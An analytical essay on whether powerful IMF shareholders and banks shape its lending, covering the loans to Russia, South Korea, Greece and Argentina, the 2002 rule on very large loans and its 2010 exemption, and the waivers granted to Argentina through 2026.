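Supporters of the loans argued that refusing Russia could lead to economic collapse and a return to dictatorship in a country with a huge nuclear arsenal. David Peretz, the British director on the IMF's board, said in April 1992 that the board had to assume that some reform programme would survive. In 1995 many directors doubted that Russia would keep its promises. The French director complained that Russian programmes were agreed in spring and that "everything falls apart in summer". The board still approved the loan unanimously, and many directors indicated that they did so only because refusal would do too much harm to Russia and the world.

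*Russia and the IMF* calls the predictions of civil war in a nuclear superpower overblown, and suggests that they encouraged investors to keep buying high-interest Russian debt because they believed the IMF would step in again. If so, the predictions helped Russia borrow more before it failed.

When the IMF stopped paying in August 1998, ordinary Russians suffered badly from the crisis. Prices rose by an estimated 38 percent in September alone. But Russia did not descend into civil war or return to communist rule. According to Odling-Smee, the new government kept its budget and monetary policy reasonably tight after a short injection of money into the banks, although Stone had predicted in November that it would make matters worse by printing money and imposing price controls. The economy recovered, and from 2000 Russia no longer needed IMF loans. Its debt to the IMF fell from 19.3 billion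 dollars at the end of 1998 to 5.1 billion five years later.

The IMF's refusal explains only part of the improvement. Oil prices rose, the cheaper rouble probably helped Russian producers, and the government had to control its deficit because hardly anyone would lend to it. The government also hoped for a new IMF loan, so the IMF kept some influence even while withholding money.

A cut-off might have been more dangerous earlier in the decade, when Yeltsin's hold on power was weaker. The worst political violence in Moscow came in October 1993, when the army shelled the parliament building on Yeltsin's orders. The IMF had paid out 1.5 billion dollars three months earlier, and had declined to discuss further lending a few weeks before the shelling. The quarrel was over whether the president or parliament should govern, so the IMF's refusal should not be blamed for the violence, but the earlier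 loan had not prevented it either.

The evidence is strongest for the years just before the default. Odling-Smee concludes that a tougher line from 1996 to 1998 would have been better for both Russia and the IMF, even if it had brought on a crisis sooner, because an earlier crisis might have done less damage, but adds that this is much easier to see in hindsight. The admission carries some weight because Odling-Smee was the official in charge, although it also puts part of the blame on the G7.

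### Twenty-six post-communist countries

Stone's *Lending Credibility* (2002) also examines monthly data on 26 post-communist countries in the 1990s, because Russia could be a special case. Suspensions were shorter for large countries and for those that received a lot of American aid. These countries also followed the IMF's advice less closely, as Stone's model of the commitment problem predicts. Stone's later study of Africa found no such effect for aid from other donors.

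Stone summarises these results in two ways. *Reforming the IMF?* (Stone 2000) says that favoured countries were less likely to lose access to money if they broke their conditions, while the African study says that the IMF suspended them more often. Both can be true if favoured countries broke their conditions more often. For example, the IMF might suspend an ordinary country for both of its two violations and a favoured country for three of its six.

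Stone also found that governments with less reason to fear a suspension ran larger deficits and had higher inflation. Inflation differed more between a very large country such as Russia and a very small one such as Slovakia than between a very left-wing government and a very right-wing one. Even so, IMF programmes seemed to lower inflation somewhat in the largest countries too.

The result for American aid is better evidence of political favouritism than the result for size, because the IMF may hesitate to punish a large country simply to protect foreign banks and neighbouring economies from its collapse. The findings on inflation are less certain because Stone had to estimate each country's risk of punishment. If that estimate reflects size and American aid, anything else that made large or heavily aided countries prone to inflation could produce the same pattern. Stone also designed the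 model after studying Russia's dealings with the IMF from 1992 to 1996, so those years illustrate the theory but cannot test it.

Leniency towards Russia did not necessarily ruin the IMF's reputation elsewhere. Stone argues that a lender can treat borrowers differently and still frighten most of them, as long as they know which group they belong to. Officials told Stone, "Bulgaria is not Russia!", and a Bulgarian government that understood this would not expect the same leniency.

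### South Korea's loan

In late 1997 investors were pulling money out of East Asia, and South Korea was running out of the foreign currency its banks needed to repay short-term loans. On 4 December the IMF approved a loan of about 21 billion dollars, its largest until then. Some conditions were ordinary crisis measures, such as higher interest rates and action on failing banks. Others opened Korean markets to foreigners. The government agreed to raise the limit on foreign ownership of listed shares from 26 to 50 percent by the end of the year, and to 55 percent a year later. It also agreed to let foreign banks set up subsidiaries and to phase out several import restrictions.

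South Korea was an important partner of the United States, with a defence treaty and American troops on its soil. In *Lobbying for Conditionality*, Park and Stone report evidence that the United States insisted on intrusive financial conditions for Korea over the objections of other members of the IMF's board. They add that the United States was able to determine the size and main terms of the loan despite the scepticism of other leading members. They cite earlier research by Stone that attributes the financial conditions to lobbying by American firms.

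The evidence that the United States pressed for these conditions is stronger than the evidence of its motives. Park and Stone only summarise the Korean case, and their data on lobbying begin in 1999. The IMF also favoured open financial markets at the time and could have asked for some of the same reforms without American pressure. Foreign investment would have brought in foreign currency that Korea badly needed, although letting foreigners buy banks does little to help a country meet payments due the following week.

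Indonesia also borrowed from the IMF in 1997, and Park and Stone report that the United States insisted on intrusive financial conditions there too. Yet Stone wrote in 1999 that Indonesia had proved too important to be allowed to fail. Its importance seems to have brought it both money and stricter terms.

The difference between Russia and Korea makes sense if a powerful shareholder cares about what a condition requires as well as who has to meet it. In the invented example from the section on Africa, the lender could credibly threaten an important borrower with only 2.5 months of suspension, because holding out was worth 10 units to the lender and it lost 4 units each month. Suppose the condition now opens a banking market, and the lender's main shareholder would gain another 15 units if holding out forced the borrower to comply. Holding out is then worth 25 units, so the lender can credibly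 threaten up to 6.25 months of suspension. The borrower would lose 6.25 units in that time, more than the 5 it would gain by breaking the condition, so it complies.

Most of the targets Russia missed concerned taxes and the budget deficit. The United States wanted Russia to meet these targets, but it gained little directly from Russian tax revenue and had a strong interest in keeping Yeltsin in power.

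In 1996 the IMF pressed Russia to open its treasury bill market further to foreigners, with strong support from the G7 and especially the United States. The Russian government also wanted this, hoping that foreign buyers would bring down interest rates. The central bank feared that foreign money could leave as quickly as it came, but gave way in early 1997. Odling-Smee thinks that the change made markets more volatile before the default, but that the crisis would have happened anyway.

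The comparison between the two countries is limited because the evidence shows American influence at different stages. The Russian evidence is mostly about what the IMF did after Russia missed its targets, while the Korean evidence is about the conditions the IMF set at the start. A shareholder could demand a tough condition and later lose interest in whether the borrower met it.

### What banks want from the IMF

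Private banks can also push the IMF to be more lenient or more strict. Banks that have lent heavily to a country in crisis want the IMF to provide money quickly so that the country can repay them. Banks that hope to expand there want the IMF to insist on financial reforms, and some banks want both.

Research that Park and Stone review supports each possibility. Countries that owe more to American banks take part in IMF programmes more often, receive larger loans and can bargain for less extensive conditions. Members of the US House of Representatives who received more campaign money from large international banks were more likely to vote to fund the IMF. But banks have also won conditions that suit them when the IMF needed them to contribute money or reschedule debts. Loan conditions on the financial sector also make it more attractive for American firms to buy banks and other financial companies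 in the borrowing country.

Park and Stone tested whether the kind of lobbying explains the difference. They used the lobbying reports that companies file in the United States, which show how much a company lobbied and on which general topics. They matched reports from financial companies among the world's 500 largest firms with the conditions in IMF programmes, allowing for lasting differences between countries and changes from year to year.

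| Lobbying by large financial companies | IMF conditions that followed |
|---|---|
| Mainly about banking and finance | More conditions on finance, debt and labour markets, and more numerical performance criteria |
| Across many topics, or aimed at the House of Representatives | Fewer conditions of all these kinds |

Their explanation is that banks normally lobby for particular reforms, but when a large debtor is close to collapse, the banks use every contact they have in Washington to get it rescued. The banks don't ask for weaker conditions, but the urgency they create pushes the IMF to reach a deal, so the borrower can bargain for easier terms.

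Several checks support a link with lobbying. Lobbying by non-financial companies had no comparable effect, and neither did lobbying by financial companies after the IMF had negotiated a programme. Lobbying about banking had no effect on conditions unrelated to debt repayment or financial openness. Companies that already owned businesses in the borrowing countries did about 35 percent of the lobbying but accounted for about 75 percent of the effects.

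The result for broad lobbying is harder to interpret. A severe crisis makes banks lobby more, but it also gives the IMF and the US government their own reasons to agree a loan quickly, so the conditions might have been lighter even if the banks had not lobbied. Countries also do not enter IMF programmes at random, and Park and Stone have not yet accounted for this. The lobbying reports list only general topics, so they can't show that a bank asked for a particular condition in a particular country, which is the claim people make about Korea.

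## Greece, 2010 to 2016

In the 1990s the IMF could lend as much as it liked to a country such as South Korea if its board agreed that the circumstances were exceptional. In 2002 it adopted a rule meant to stop it from making very large loans to governments that might be unable to repay their debts. Greece did not meet the rule's requirements in May 2010, and the board changed the rule and approved the loan at the same meeting. Unlike the IMF's earlier decisions to excuse Russia's broken promises, this change loosened a limit the IMF had placed on its own lending.

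### The 2002 rule on very large loans

The IMF normally limits a country's borrowing to a multiple of its quota. In 2010 the limits were twice the quota in any one year and six times in total. From 1983 the board could exceed its limits in "exceptional circumstances", a phrase it deliberately left undefined. *The IMF's Exceptional Access Policy* (Abrams and Arora, 2024) counts eleven loans under this exception between 1995 and 2002.

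*Living with Rules* (Schadler, 2016) describes two worries about these loans. The first is that investors have less reason to lend carefully if they expect the IMF to rescue their debtors. The second is that wide discretion exposes the IMF to political pressure, which staff feared could lead it to lend even when a country's debt was probably unsustainable.

From 2002 a country therefore had to pass four tests to borrow above the limits:

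1. It had an exceptional need for foreign currency.
2. There was a high probability that its public debt was sustainable, which in practice meant that the debt would stop growing faster than the economy and then start to fall relative to it.
3. It could expect to borrow from private investors again before it had finished repaying the IMF.
4. Its programme had a reasonably strong chance of success, given its politics and administration as well as its plans.

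A government that failed the second test could still get a large loan if it restructured its debt, with its creditors accepting losses or later repayment.

The rule was an attempt to solve the commitment problem by setting the standard before any particular borrower needed money. Staff also had to consult the board early and evaluate each large loan after it ended. *The IMF Executive Board and the Euro Area Crisis* (De Las Casas, 2016) explains that the board's bigger role was meant to counter political pressure, particularly from major shareholders.

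The staff and the board considered whether a danger to other countries should count as a separate ground for a large loan, but rejected the idea because it would favour large members. The board could still change its rule at any time, including during a crisis.

### How the exemption reached the board

In October 2009 a new Greek government announced that the year's budget deficit would be about 12.5 percent of national output (GDP), not 4 percent. Even that estimate was too low. Public debt stood at 129 percent of GDP at the end of the year, and foreigners held three-quarters of it. By April 2010 investors were demanding much higher interest, and Greece had a large repayment due in May.

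The obvious way to satisfy the IMF's rule was to restructure the debt. The European Commission, the European Central Bank and some euro area governments refused, and Greece accepted this as a condition of getting European money. The Europeans formally brought in the IMF only in late March, and a former IMF official later said that by then it was too late for restructuring.

That remark comes from the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF and the Crises in Greece, Ireland, and Portugal* (2016). The office, which reviews the IMF's work independently of its management, found that senior IMF officials were almost evenly split over whether Greece could avoid restructuring its debt. They compromised by calling the debt sustainable, but not with a high probability. Schadler, who wrote a background paper for the office, doubts that many of the staff involved believed this, because most of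 those interviewed held one of the two opposing views.

The compromise still failed the second test, so management proposed an exemption. Under it, the IMF could make a very large loan despite significant doubts about the debt if the crisis had a high risk of spreading to other countries. The IMF's lawyers said the board had no power to make an exception for Greece alone, so the exemption had to apply to every member. The IMF soon used it for Ireland and Portugal.

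Directors received the loan documents on 5 and 6 May for a meeting on Sunday 9 May. The exemption took up three sentences of the staff report. Management had been considering how to change the rule since at least late April, but had not told the board. According to De Las Casas, internal documents record a concern that changing the rule openly might damage confidence in the programme, and a staff suggestion to do it quietly by including the change in the report. Several directors didn't realise what the sentences meant until a director raised the matter at the meeting. The board could not vote on the loan and the exemption separately, and one director later described feeling "cornered".

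There is no evidence that any government asked for the exemption. Schadler found that many of the officials interviewed were not fully aware of the rule. European governments influenced the decision by ruling out the restructuring that would have satisfied the rule. The IMF's management, which was eager to take part, then found a way around it.

The IMF agreed to lend €30 billion, or 32 times Greece's quota, alongside €80 billion from euro area governments. It could instead have lent about €5.6 billion, within its normal limits, and left the Europeans to find the rest or accept a restructuring. It could also have given only technical advice. But by 9 May the euro area governments, which held over 30 percent of the board's votes, had publicly endorsed the full package, so a refusal would have been a public defeat for them.

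### The directors who objected and the banks at risk

*Board meeting on Greece's request for an SBA* (2014), a confidential memorandum written the day after the meeting and later leaked, lists the main objections. Each director named here may also represent other countries.

| Objection | Directors who raised it |
|---|---|
| The programme should have included a debt restructuring | Argentina, Brazil, India, Russia, Switzerland |
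| The programme was extremely risky | Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Russia |
| Slightly weaker growth could make the debt unmanageable | China, Switzerland |
| Staff had changed the rule without the board's prior approval | Switzerland, supported by Australia, Brazil and Iran |

The Brazilian director on the IMF's board warned of "a bailout of Greece's private sector bondholders, mainly European financial institutions". Greek World Media's *Secret IMF documents reveal extent of concern about 2010 Greek bailout* (2013) cites a Wall Street Journal finding that nearly a third of board members, representing more than 40 countries outside Europe, had major objections. The board still approved the loan unanimously. Many directors told evaluators that their own doubts about the programme conflicted with their governments' instructions.

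The Swiss director also asked what the IMF would do if Greece failed to carry out the cuts and reforms. John Lipsky, the IMF's second-in-command, replied that there was no plan B, according to *NZZ am Sonntag* reporting quoted in *Major IMF-Internal Disagreement Preceded the First Greek Bailout*. Lipsky came close to admitting, before Greece had received any money, that the IMF could not credibly threaten to stop paying.

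French banks had the most money at risk in the euro area's weaker economies (Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain), followed by German banks, according to the IMF staff's own evaluation of the loan, *Greece* (2013). Officials worried less about the banks' Greek bonds than about their much larger holdings elsewhere, which would lose value if investors began to expect other governments to default too.

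At the meeting, the Dutch, French and German directors passed on promises from their countries' banks to broadly maintain lending to Greece. The IMF evaluators found that such efforts had little effect, and ThePressProject's *IMF leak European banks had committed to maintain exposure in Greek bonds* reports that the banks cut their exposure by half. Unlike the Greek government's promises, the banks' promises were not conditions of the loan.

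Schadler reports that at least two banks proposed a restructuring to European governments and the IMF, offering to accept later repayment or lower interest. Their offers were almost certainly too small to make the debt sustainable, but they might have started negotiations sooner.

### What Greece still had to do

The exemption relaxed the IMF's test for making the loan, not the conditions Greece had to meet. Greece agreed to tax rises and spending cuts worth 11 percent of GDP between 2010 and 2013, on top of measures worth 5 percent that it had taken in early 2010. It raised value-added tax and abolished the extra two months' pay that public employees and pensioners received each year, with some protection for people on low incomes.

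The programme required Greece to improve its budget balance before interest payments by almost 4.5 percent of GDP a year on average, compared with 1.6 percent for large Latin American programmes in the 1980s and 1990s. Research for the IMF Independent Evaluation Office suggests that larger initial deficits more than explain the difference between the euro area and Latin American programmes, so the IMF was not necessarily harsher towards Greece. But without a debt restructuring, Greece had to keep paying its creditors in full, which meant deeper cuts.

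Greece's programme also had 22.5 structural measures a year, compared with 8.5 in IMF programmes approved in 2010. This was partly because Greece could not devalue its currency, so it needed other ways to make its exports cheaper.

The budget targets became stricter as the economy shrank. If the deficit limit is 8 percent of GDP, a government can run a deficit of €16 billion when GDP is €200 billion, but only €14.4 billion when GDP falls to €180 billion. The government then has to cut spending or raise taxes during a recession, which can make the recession worse. The IMF and its European partners routinely tightened the limits in this way to keep to the original targets.

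Greece reduced its deficit before interest by 8 percent of GDP in 2010 and 2011, slightly more than planned. It made much less progress on privatisation and on reforms to its labour market and public administration. The programme went off track after the third review, yet the IMF completed two more reviews, in July and December 2011. The IMF responded to the missed reforms mostly by making its conditions more detailed, and by the fifth review one prior action had nine parts. Greece thus got some leniency in enforcement but little in the terms. Like South Korea, it got a very large loan with intrusive conditions.

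### The second loan and the missed payment

The IMF evaluation and Schadler's paper show how far the results fell short of the forecasts.

| | Forecast in May 2010 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output from 2009 to 2012 | Down 5.5 percent | Down 17 percent |
| Unemployment in 2012 | 15 percent | 25 percent |
| Public debt | Levelling off at about 150 percent of GDP | 177 percent in 2014 |
| Borrowing from private investors | Resumes in 2012 | Only briefly, in 2014 |

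IMF staff had assumed that each euro of budget cuts would reduce output by about 50 cents. That figure was an average for rich countries that could usually offset some of the loss with lower interest rates or a weaker currency, and Greece could do neither.

In March 2012 Greece restructured its debt, reducing what it owed private creditors by 60 percent. By then, many private creditors had already been repaid or had sold their bonds. Losses on the bonds wiped out the capital of Greek banks, which then needed public money. Total public debt fell by only €62 billion, to €306 billion.

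The IMF cancelled the first loan that month, having paid out two-thirds of it, and approved a second of €28 billion. The IMF's *Greece* (2017), an evaluation of the second loan, recognises progress in reducing Greece's deficits but also great harm to Greek society. The IMF completed its last review of the loan in May 2014. The following January, Greek voters elected a government that had promised to end austerity, and its talks with the lenders stalled.

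On 30 June 2015 Greece missed a payment of about €1.5 billion to the IMF, the first advanced economy to do so. The IMF does not lend to governments that are behind on their payments to it. Three weeks later Greece paid the overdue amount with a short-term European loan. The euro area then agreed a third rescue of up to €86 billion, but the IMF refused to contribute because it considered Greece's debt unsustainable unless European governments provided more relief. In January 2016 the IMF cancelled its second loan to Greece, after paying out 43 percent of it.

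The IMF had therefore refused an important borrower, against the wishes of several major shareholders. Refusing was probably easier than in 2010. The euro area now had a permanent rescue fund and could finance Greece itself, and official lenders held most of the debt, so a Greek default threatened European banks less. The IMF also aimed its refusal largely at the creditor governments, because they were the ones who could grant debt relief.

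### Whether the exemption prevented a wider collapse

The argument for the exemption is that without it, Greece's crisis might have spread to other countries in May 2010. The bankruptcy of the American bank Lehman Brothers had caused a global panic less than two years earlier, and the euro area had no fund ready to rescue other members. In early May its governments agreed to create one with €500 billion. The IMF evaluators call the Greek programme a "holding operation" that gave the euro area time to do this, and conclude that the danger to other countries justified it. Greece kept the euro, and the worst fears about the world economy did not come true.

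It is hard to know how much of this was due to the Greek loan, because the European Central Bank also began buying government bonds that month, which helped calm investors. IMF staff had done little work on the alternatives. Schadler found that they had studied extreme events, such as a default on 80 percent of Greece's foreign debt with nothing recovered, but saw no sign that they had studied an orderly restructuring. They also had not asked whether investors might panic even with the loan, because it only postponed a restructuring. A director raised this possibility at the board meeting and got no answer.

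In mid-2011 IMF staff estimated that a default in Greece, Ireland or Portugal would have only modest effects elsewhere if the trouble stayed in those countries. That estimate doesn't show what would have happened in May 2010, before the rescue fund existed. Two days before the IMF board met that month, the lawyers Lee Buchheit and Mitu Gulati published a plan for restructuring Greece's debt in five to six months. During those months, someone would still have had to cover the payments due or persuade investors to wait.

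Critics say the loan protected creditors, which is largely an accurate description. The programme was meant to fund the repayment of bonds that fell due in 2010 and 2011, and foreign investors sharply reduced their holdings while official lenders took on more of the debt. IMF evaluators acknowledge that this left taxpayers exposed and that an early restructuring would have been better for Greece.

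But repaying creditors was also how the loan was supposed to prevent a panic, so the defence and the criticism can both be right. It is harder to say who should have paid for it. The exemption allowed the loan because of the danger to other countries, yet Greece had to repay it, and euro area governments initially charged interest 3 to 4 percentage points above a market benchmark. If the loan protected their banks, those governments had good reason to bear more of the cost. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office thinks they might have agreed to lend more on easier terms if the forecasts had been more realistic.

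The office did not judge whether the loan was right, and the experts it consulted were divided on the question. It concluded that the secretive process made it look as though Europe had imposed its decision on the IMF. Its review was incomplete because officials had prepared some sensitive documents outside the usual channels.

### The rule since 2016

In January 2016 the board abolished the exemption. Staff argued that delaying a restructuring could harm the borrower and put the IMF's money at risk, and that it encouraged investors to lend carelessly. They also doubted that delay would stop a crisis from spreading, which had been the reason for the exemption in 2010, because it left the debt problem unsolved.

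However, the board did not fully restore the 2002 rule. A country whose debt is sustainable, but not with a high probability, can still get a very large loan if financing from other sources makes the debt more sustainable and better protects the IMF's money. A restructuring can count towards this even if it doesn't bring the country up to the old standard. The IMF has made its large loans to Argentina since 2018 under this provision.

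The 2016 version still appears to be in force in 2026, although the IMF has separately changed its rules for lending in wartime. *Management Implementation Plan for the IEO Evaluation* (Sbrancia, Ari and Yackovlev, 2025) says that a full review will start only after the IMF finishes its current review of programme design and conditions.

The later review will consider whether to bring back an "exceptional circumstances" clause for rare cases in which a country fails the tests but there are strategic or political reasons to lend. In December 2024 most directors were open to considering this, though many had reservations about equal treatment. The argument for the clause is that without it, staff may feel pressure to find that a country has passed. *The IMF's Exceptional Access Policy* (Hagan 2025) instead proposes a fixed cap on loans to countries whose debt is in the doubtful middle category.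 An open exception would be more honest than what happened in 2010, but it would also return to shareholders much of the discretion that the 2002 rule took away.

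## Argentina from 2001 to 2026

In April 2025 the IMF approved a $20 billion loan to Argentina, the country's 23rd, according to Reuters' *Argentina reaches IMF staff deal, opening door to $1 billion* (2026). Argentina has since missed its target for foreign currency reserves at both completed reviews, and the IMF has paid both times. In December 2001 the IMF refused to pay Argentina during a bank run. Comparing the same country at different times removes some of the differences that make it hard to compare, say, Russia with South Korea.

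### The refusal of December 2001

In 1991 Argentina fixed the peso by law at one US dollar. This ended very high inflation, but the government could no longer devalue when its exports became too expensive, and it needed investors to trust its budget. The government missed its annual deficit target every year from 1994. According to a 2004 evaluation by the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, the IMF repeatedly granted waivers to keep its loans going.

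By late 2000 the economy had been in recession for two years, and investors doubted that the peg would last. The IMF doubled an existing loan to about 14 billion dollars in January 2001 and raised it to about 22 billion in September. The new US administration of George W. Bush disliked such rescues because it thought they protected investors from their own mistakes. Its Treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, reluctantly accepted the September increase, and the Treasury pressed to reserve 3 billion dollars of the new money for restructuring Argentina's debt.

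The money did not restore confidence. On 1 December, after heavy withdrawals, the government limited the cash people could take out of their bank accounts to 250 dollars a week. Four days later the IMF announced that its staff could not recommend completing the review, so Argentina did not receive a payment of about 1.3 billion dollars. The deficit was far above its target, and staff no longer believed that the government could keep the peg, pay its debts and balance its budget at the same time. The US administration did not try to get the payment released.

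Riots broke out within two weeks of the IMF's refusal to release 1.3 billion dollars, and more than 30 people died. President Fernando de la Rúa resigned on 20 December 2001, and a successor soon announced a default on most of the debt to private creditors. In January the government abandoned the peso's peg to the dollar. Output fell by about 11 percent in 2002, and more than half the population was below the poverty line. The IMF's refusal probably brought the collapse forward, but did not cause it, because the bank run had started earlier and the money would not have covered the government's needs for long.

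The IMF could refuse Argentina more easily in December 2001 than it could have a year earlier. Investors had already had months to sell Argentine bonds, so a default was less likely to start a panic in other countries. The Bush administration also saw some benefit in letting creditors take losses. In the invented example from the section on Africa, the lender would then gain more than 10 units by holding out and lose less than 4 units a month.

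Argentina was also less useful to Washington than Turkey, which had a financial crisis in 2001 too. Turkey borders Iraq and hosted American aircraft. In February 2002 the IMF approved a new loan to Turkey of about $16 billion. But Turkey was also carrying out its programme better than Argentina, so location was not the only difference.

The refusal did enforce the loan conditions, but it came late. The evaluation office concluded that the IMF should have stopped supporting the peg sooner and used the money to reduce the harm from ending it.

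The IMF also soon gave way. Argentina still owed it about 14 billion dollars, and the new government made clear that it might stop repaying. In January 2003, at the urging of the G7 governments, the IMF approved a short-term loan that mainly covered payments due to the IMF itself. That September, Argentina withheld a payment of 2.9 billion dollars for a couple of days, until it and the IMF agreed on a new three-year loan with terms Argentina could accept. The economy was growing quickly by then, and in January 2006 Argentina paid off its whole debt to the IMF ahead of schedule.

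### The record loan of 2018 and its replacement

In 2018 investors began pulling money out of Argentina again. The president, Mauricio Macri, was on good terms with investors and with Washington. In June the IMF approved a loan of 50 billion dollars, and four months later, after the peso had fallen further, it raised the total to about 57 billion, the largest loan in the IMF's history. The loan was almost 13 times Argentina's quota, based on figures in the IMF's *Staff Report for the 2026 Article IV Consultation*.

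The United States openly supported the loan. President Donald Trump endorsed Macri and his economic plan, and Mauricio Claver-Carone, who represented the United States at the IMF in 2018, said in 2020 that he had led the effort to secure the money. Many in Argentina took his statement as proof that Washington had wanted to help Macri win re-election. Claver-Carone was well placed to know how the loan was secured, but he was campaigning to head the Inter-American Development Bank when he spoke, which gave him a reason to claim credit for helping a Latin American country. The IMF's management also liked Macri's policies and may not have needed much persuading.

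Despite the loan, Macri lost a nationwide primary election by a wide margin in August 2019, and the peso collapsed. The government postponed some debt payments and then restricted purchases of dollars. The IMF held back about 5.4 billion dollars it was due to pay in September, although Argentina had passed all four of its reviews. By then Argentina had drawn about 44 billion dollars, or 78 percent of the loan.

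In an evaluation at the end of 2021, IMF staff concluded that the programme had not achieved its main aims. It had depended on confidence returning quickly, and confidence did not return. Restructuring the debt or limiting outflows of money earlier might have made the programme sturdier, but Macri's government had ruled both out. The evaluation deals mainly with economic design, so it is weak evidence either way about American pressure.

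Argentina drew 44 billion dollars under its 2018 IMF loan and could not repay it on schedule, so in March 2022 the IMF lent it the money to do so. The new loan was for 31.914 billion special drawing rights (SDR), the IMF's accounting unit, the same amount Argentina had drawn.

The president was now Alberto Fernández, a Peronist who had criticised the 2018 loan. Weeks before the IMF approved the new loan, he told Vladimir Putin in Moscow that Argentina should depend less on the IMF and the United States. The IMF still treated the country leniently. Its list of reviews shows waivers in December 2022 and at the fourth review in spring 2023, and more followed in August 2023 and January 2024. The December review released about 6 billion dollars, according to LatinNews' *IMF completes third Argentina agreement review*. One of the worst droughts in decades cut Argentina's farm exports in 2023, which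 explains some of the missed loan conditions, but the government had also overspent.

Javier Milei, a libertarian economist, became president in December 2023 and cut public spending sharply. At the eighth review, in 2024, IMF staff found that Argentina had met all its targets, according to Central Banking's *IMF reaches staff-level agreement with Argentina on EFF*. By the end of that year Argentina had drawn 97 percent of the replacement loan.

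### A reserves target missed twice

On 11 April 2025, the IMF approved the current loan of $20 billion over four years, which adds to what Argentina already owed. The IMF paid $12 billion at the start and releases only about 5 to 10 percent of the total after each later review, so it gave up much of its leverage early.

A central aim of the programme is to rebuild Argentina's net international reserves, which were negative. Net reserves are the central bank's foreign currency and gold minus what it owes in foreign currency, such as swap lines from other central banks and the reserves that commercial banks must keep with it.

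The table gives the binding targets from the staff report on the second review. The reserves columns show the change since the end of 2024, after the agreed adjustments for events such as late foreign aid. The primary surplus is the government's revenue minus its spending excluding interest, totaled from January of each year.

| Review | Reserves target (billion dollars) | Result | Surplus target (trillion pesos) | Result | Decision |
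|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (May and June 2025 targets) | Up 0.2 | Down 3.3 | 6.1 | 6.9 | On 31 July 2025 the board granted a waiver, lowered the next reserves target and paid 2 billion dollars |
| Second (December 2025 targets) | Down no more than 1.6 | Down 12.1 | 10.9 | 11.8 | On 21 May 2026 the board granted a waiver, lowered the June 2026 targets and paid 1 billion dollars |
| Third (June 2026 targets) | Down no more than 8.6 | Ahead of target, according to the IMF | 6.9 | Press reports conflict | Staff agreed on 27 October 2026; by 3 December the board had not voted |

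Argentina missed its reserves target at the first review, partly through bad luck and partly by choice. According to the IMF's *First Review Under the Extended Arrangement Under the Extended Fund Facility* (2025), it had lost about 1.5 billion dollars more than expected in the weeks before the loan began. The government also preferred to let the market set the exchange rate and to keep inflation falling. Buying dollars would have weakened the peso and pushed prices up.

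Staff justified the waiver on the grounds that the government had begun to borrow and buy dollars as corrective action. They predicted that net reserves would rise from minus $8.2 billion in April to minus $2.6 billion by December. The December figure was $5 billion lower than in the original plan, and staff expected Argentina to catch up only at the end of 2027. The board also rescheduled the remaining reviews, partly to allow more time to rebuild reserves.

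The prediction was wrong. Argentines bought large amounts of dollars before the October 2025 congressional elections, and the central bank and the treasury sold reserves to support the peso. By the end of the year, net reserves were about $10 billion below the target, a gap equal to half the loan.

Staff again based the waiver on corrective action. The central bank had started buying dollars daily in January 2026 and had bought $8.2 billion by mid-May. Net reserves rose by only about $5 billion because Argentina also had foreign debts to pay.

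The board then lowered the reserves target for June 2026 by 11.8 billion dollars, from a rise of 3.2 billion since the end of 2024 to a fall of 8.6 billion. Reserves had fallen by 12.1 billion by December 2025, so Argentina needed to gain about 3.5 billion in six months to meet the new target. It had already gained about 4.8 billion when staff wrote their report in early May. The new target therefore seems to have required Argentina mostly to keep the reserves it had, though the comparison is approximate because the IMF also changed the exchange rates it uses to value reserves.

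The IMF's published account of the second review is somewhat inconsistent. Its press release calls implementation of the programme strong, while the summary of the directors' discussion calls performance mixed until the end of 2025. Argentina's director objected to the word "mixed", blamed the missed target on a speculative attack and argued that overly ambitious targets encourage such attacks. The director also acknowledged that the government and IMF staff might have disagreed in October 2025 about how far to let the peso fall.

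### Washington's rescue in autumn 2025

In October 2025 the US Treasury agreed to swap up to 20 billion dollars for pesos with Argentina's central bank. In a swap, the central bank gets dollars and reverses the exchange later, so it works like a loan. The money came from the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which the Treasury can use without congressional approval for each operation. The Treasury also bought pesos on the market. Before Argentina's elections, Trump said the United States would not be generous with the country if Milei lost. Milei's party won, and the pressure on the peso eased.

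Argentina used 2.5 billion dollars of the swap and repaid it in late December with a credit line of the same size from the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. The IMF subtracts such lines when it calculates net reserves, so the American money could not help Argentina meet its target.

IMF staff described the American support as unprecedented and acknowledged that it had helped stabilise the situation. Argentina's director called it decisive. The support shows how much the Trump administration valued Milei's government, but there is no public record of the administration asking the IMF for either waiver, and the first waiver came more than two months before the swap. Washington may not have needed to send all its help through the IMF, since Dreher, Lang and colleagues found that the United States tends to help friendly governments openly with its own money.

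### A smaller surplus and a vote still to come

The budget has been Milei's strongest argument with the IMF, but its targets have become easier too. *The IMF Third Review of Argentina Will Test a Fiscal Target* (Morales, 2026) reports that the goal for the 2026 primary surplus fell from 2.2 to 1.4 percent of national output. The difference is about 9 trillion pesos, or 6.5 billion dollars at the May 2026 exchange rate. The IMF's board also lowered the binding target for the first half of the year from 8.5 to 6.9 trillion pesos.

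The IMF attributes the smaller surplus mainly to lower estimates of Argentina's interest payments. Milei's rule is that the government should run no deficit after paying interest, so lower interest payments mean it needs a smaller surplus before interest. However, the government's figures leave out interest on bonds that pay nothing until they mature. IMF staff calculate that including the inflation-adjusted part of this interest would turn the small overall surplus of 2025 into a deficit of about 0.8 percent of output.

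Some press reports said Argentina missed a fiscal target in July 2026, for the first time under this programme. But Arbia (2026), in *Cómo seguirá el acuerdo con el FMI luego de la aprobación*, reports that Argentina met its fiscal and reserves targets for the third review. Both could be right if Argentina missed only a July target, because the binding target was for the end of June. If it missed the June target, the board would have to grant a waiver for the budget as well. The IMF's staff report would settle this, but the IMF usually publishes it only after the board votes.

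IMF staff and the government reached agreement on the third review on 27 October. The IMF said in a statement, quoted in La Capital de Mar del Plata's *El FMI y la Argentina alcanzaron un acuerdo técnico* (2026), that the central bank had bought almost 16 billion dollars so far in 2026 and that reserves were ahead of Argentina's commitments. The agreement would release about 900 million dollars, slightly more than the 800 million in interest that Argentina had to pay the IMF the following week.

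Only the IMF's staff had agreed to the review, although some headlines described it as approved. The board was due to vote in early December, but on 3 December IMF officials said it would meet in mid-December instead (Perfil, *El FMI le puso fecha a la aprobación de los US$900 millones*, 2026). There is no sign that the short delay reflects a dispute.

### Why the IMF granted the waivers

American support, the size of Argentina's debt to the IMF and progress on other targets could each explain the waivers. All three were present in 2025 and 2026, so the recent reviews alone cannot show which mattered. Earlier episodes help because the circumstances were different.

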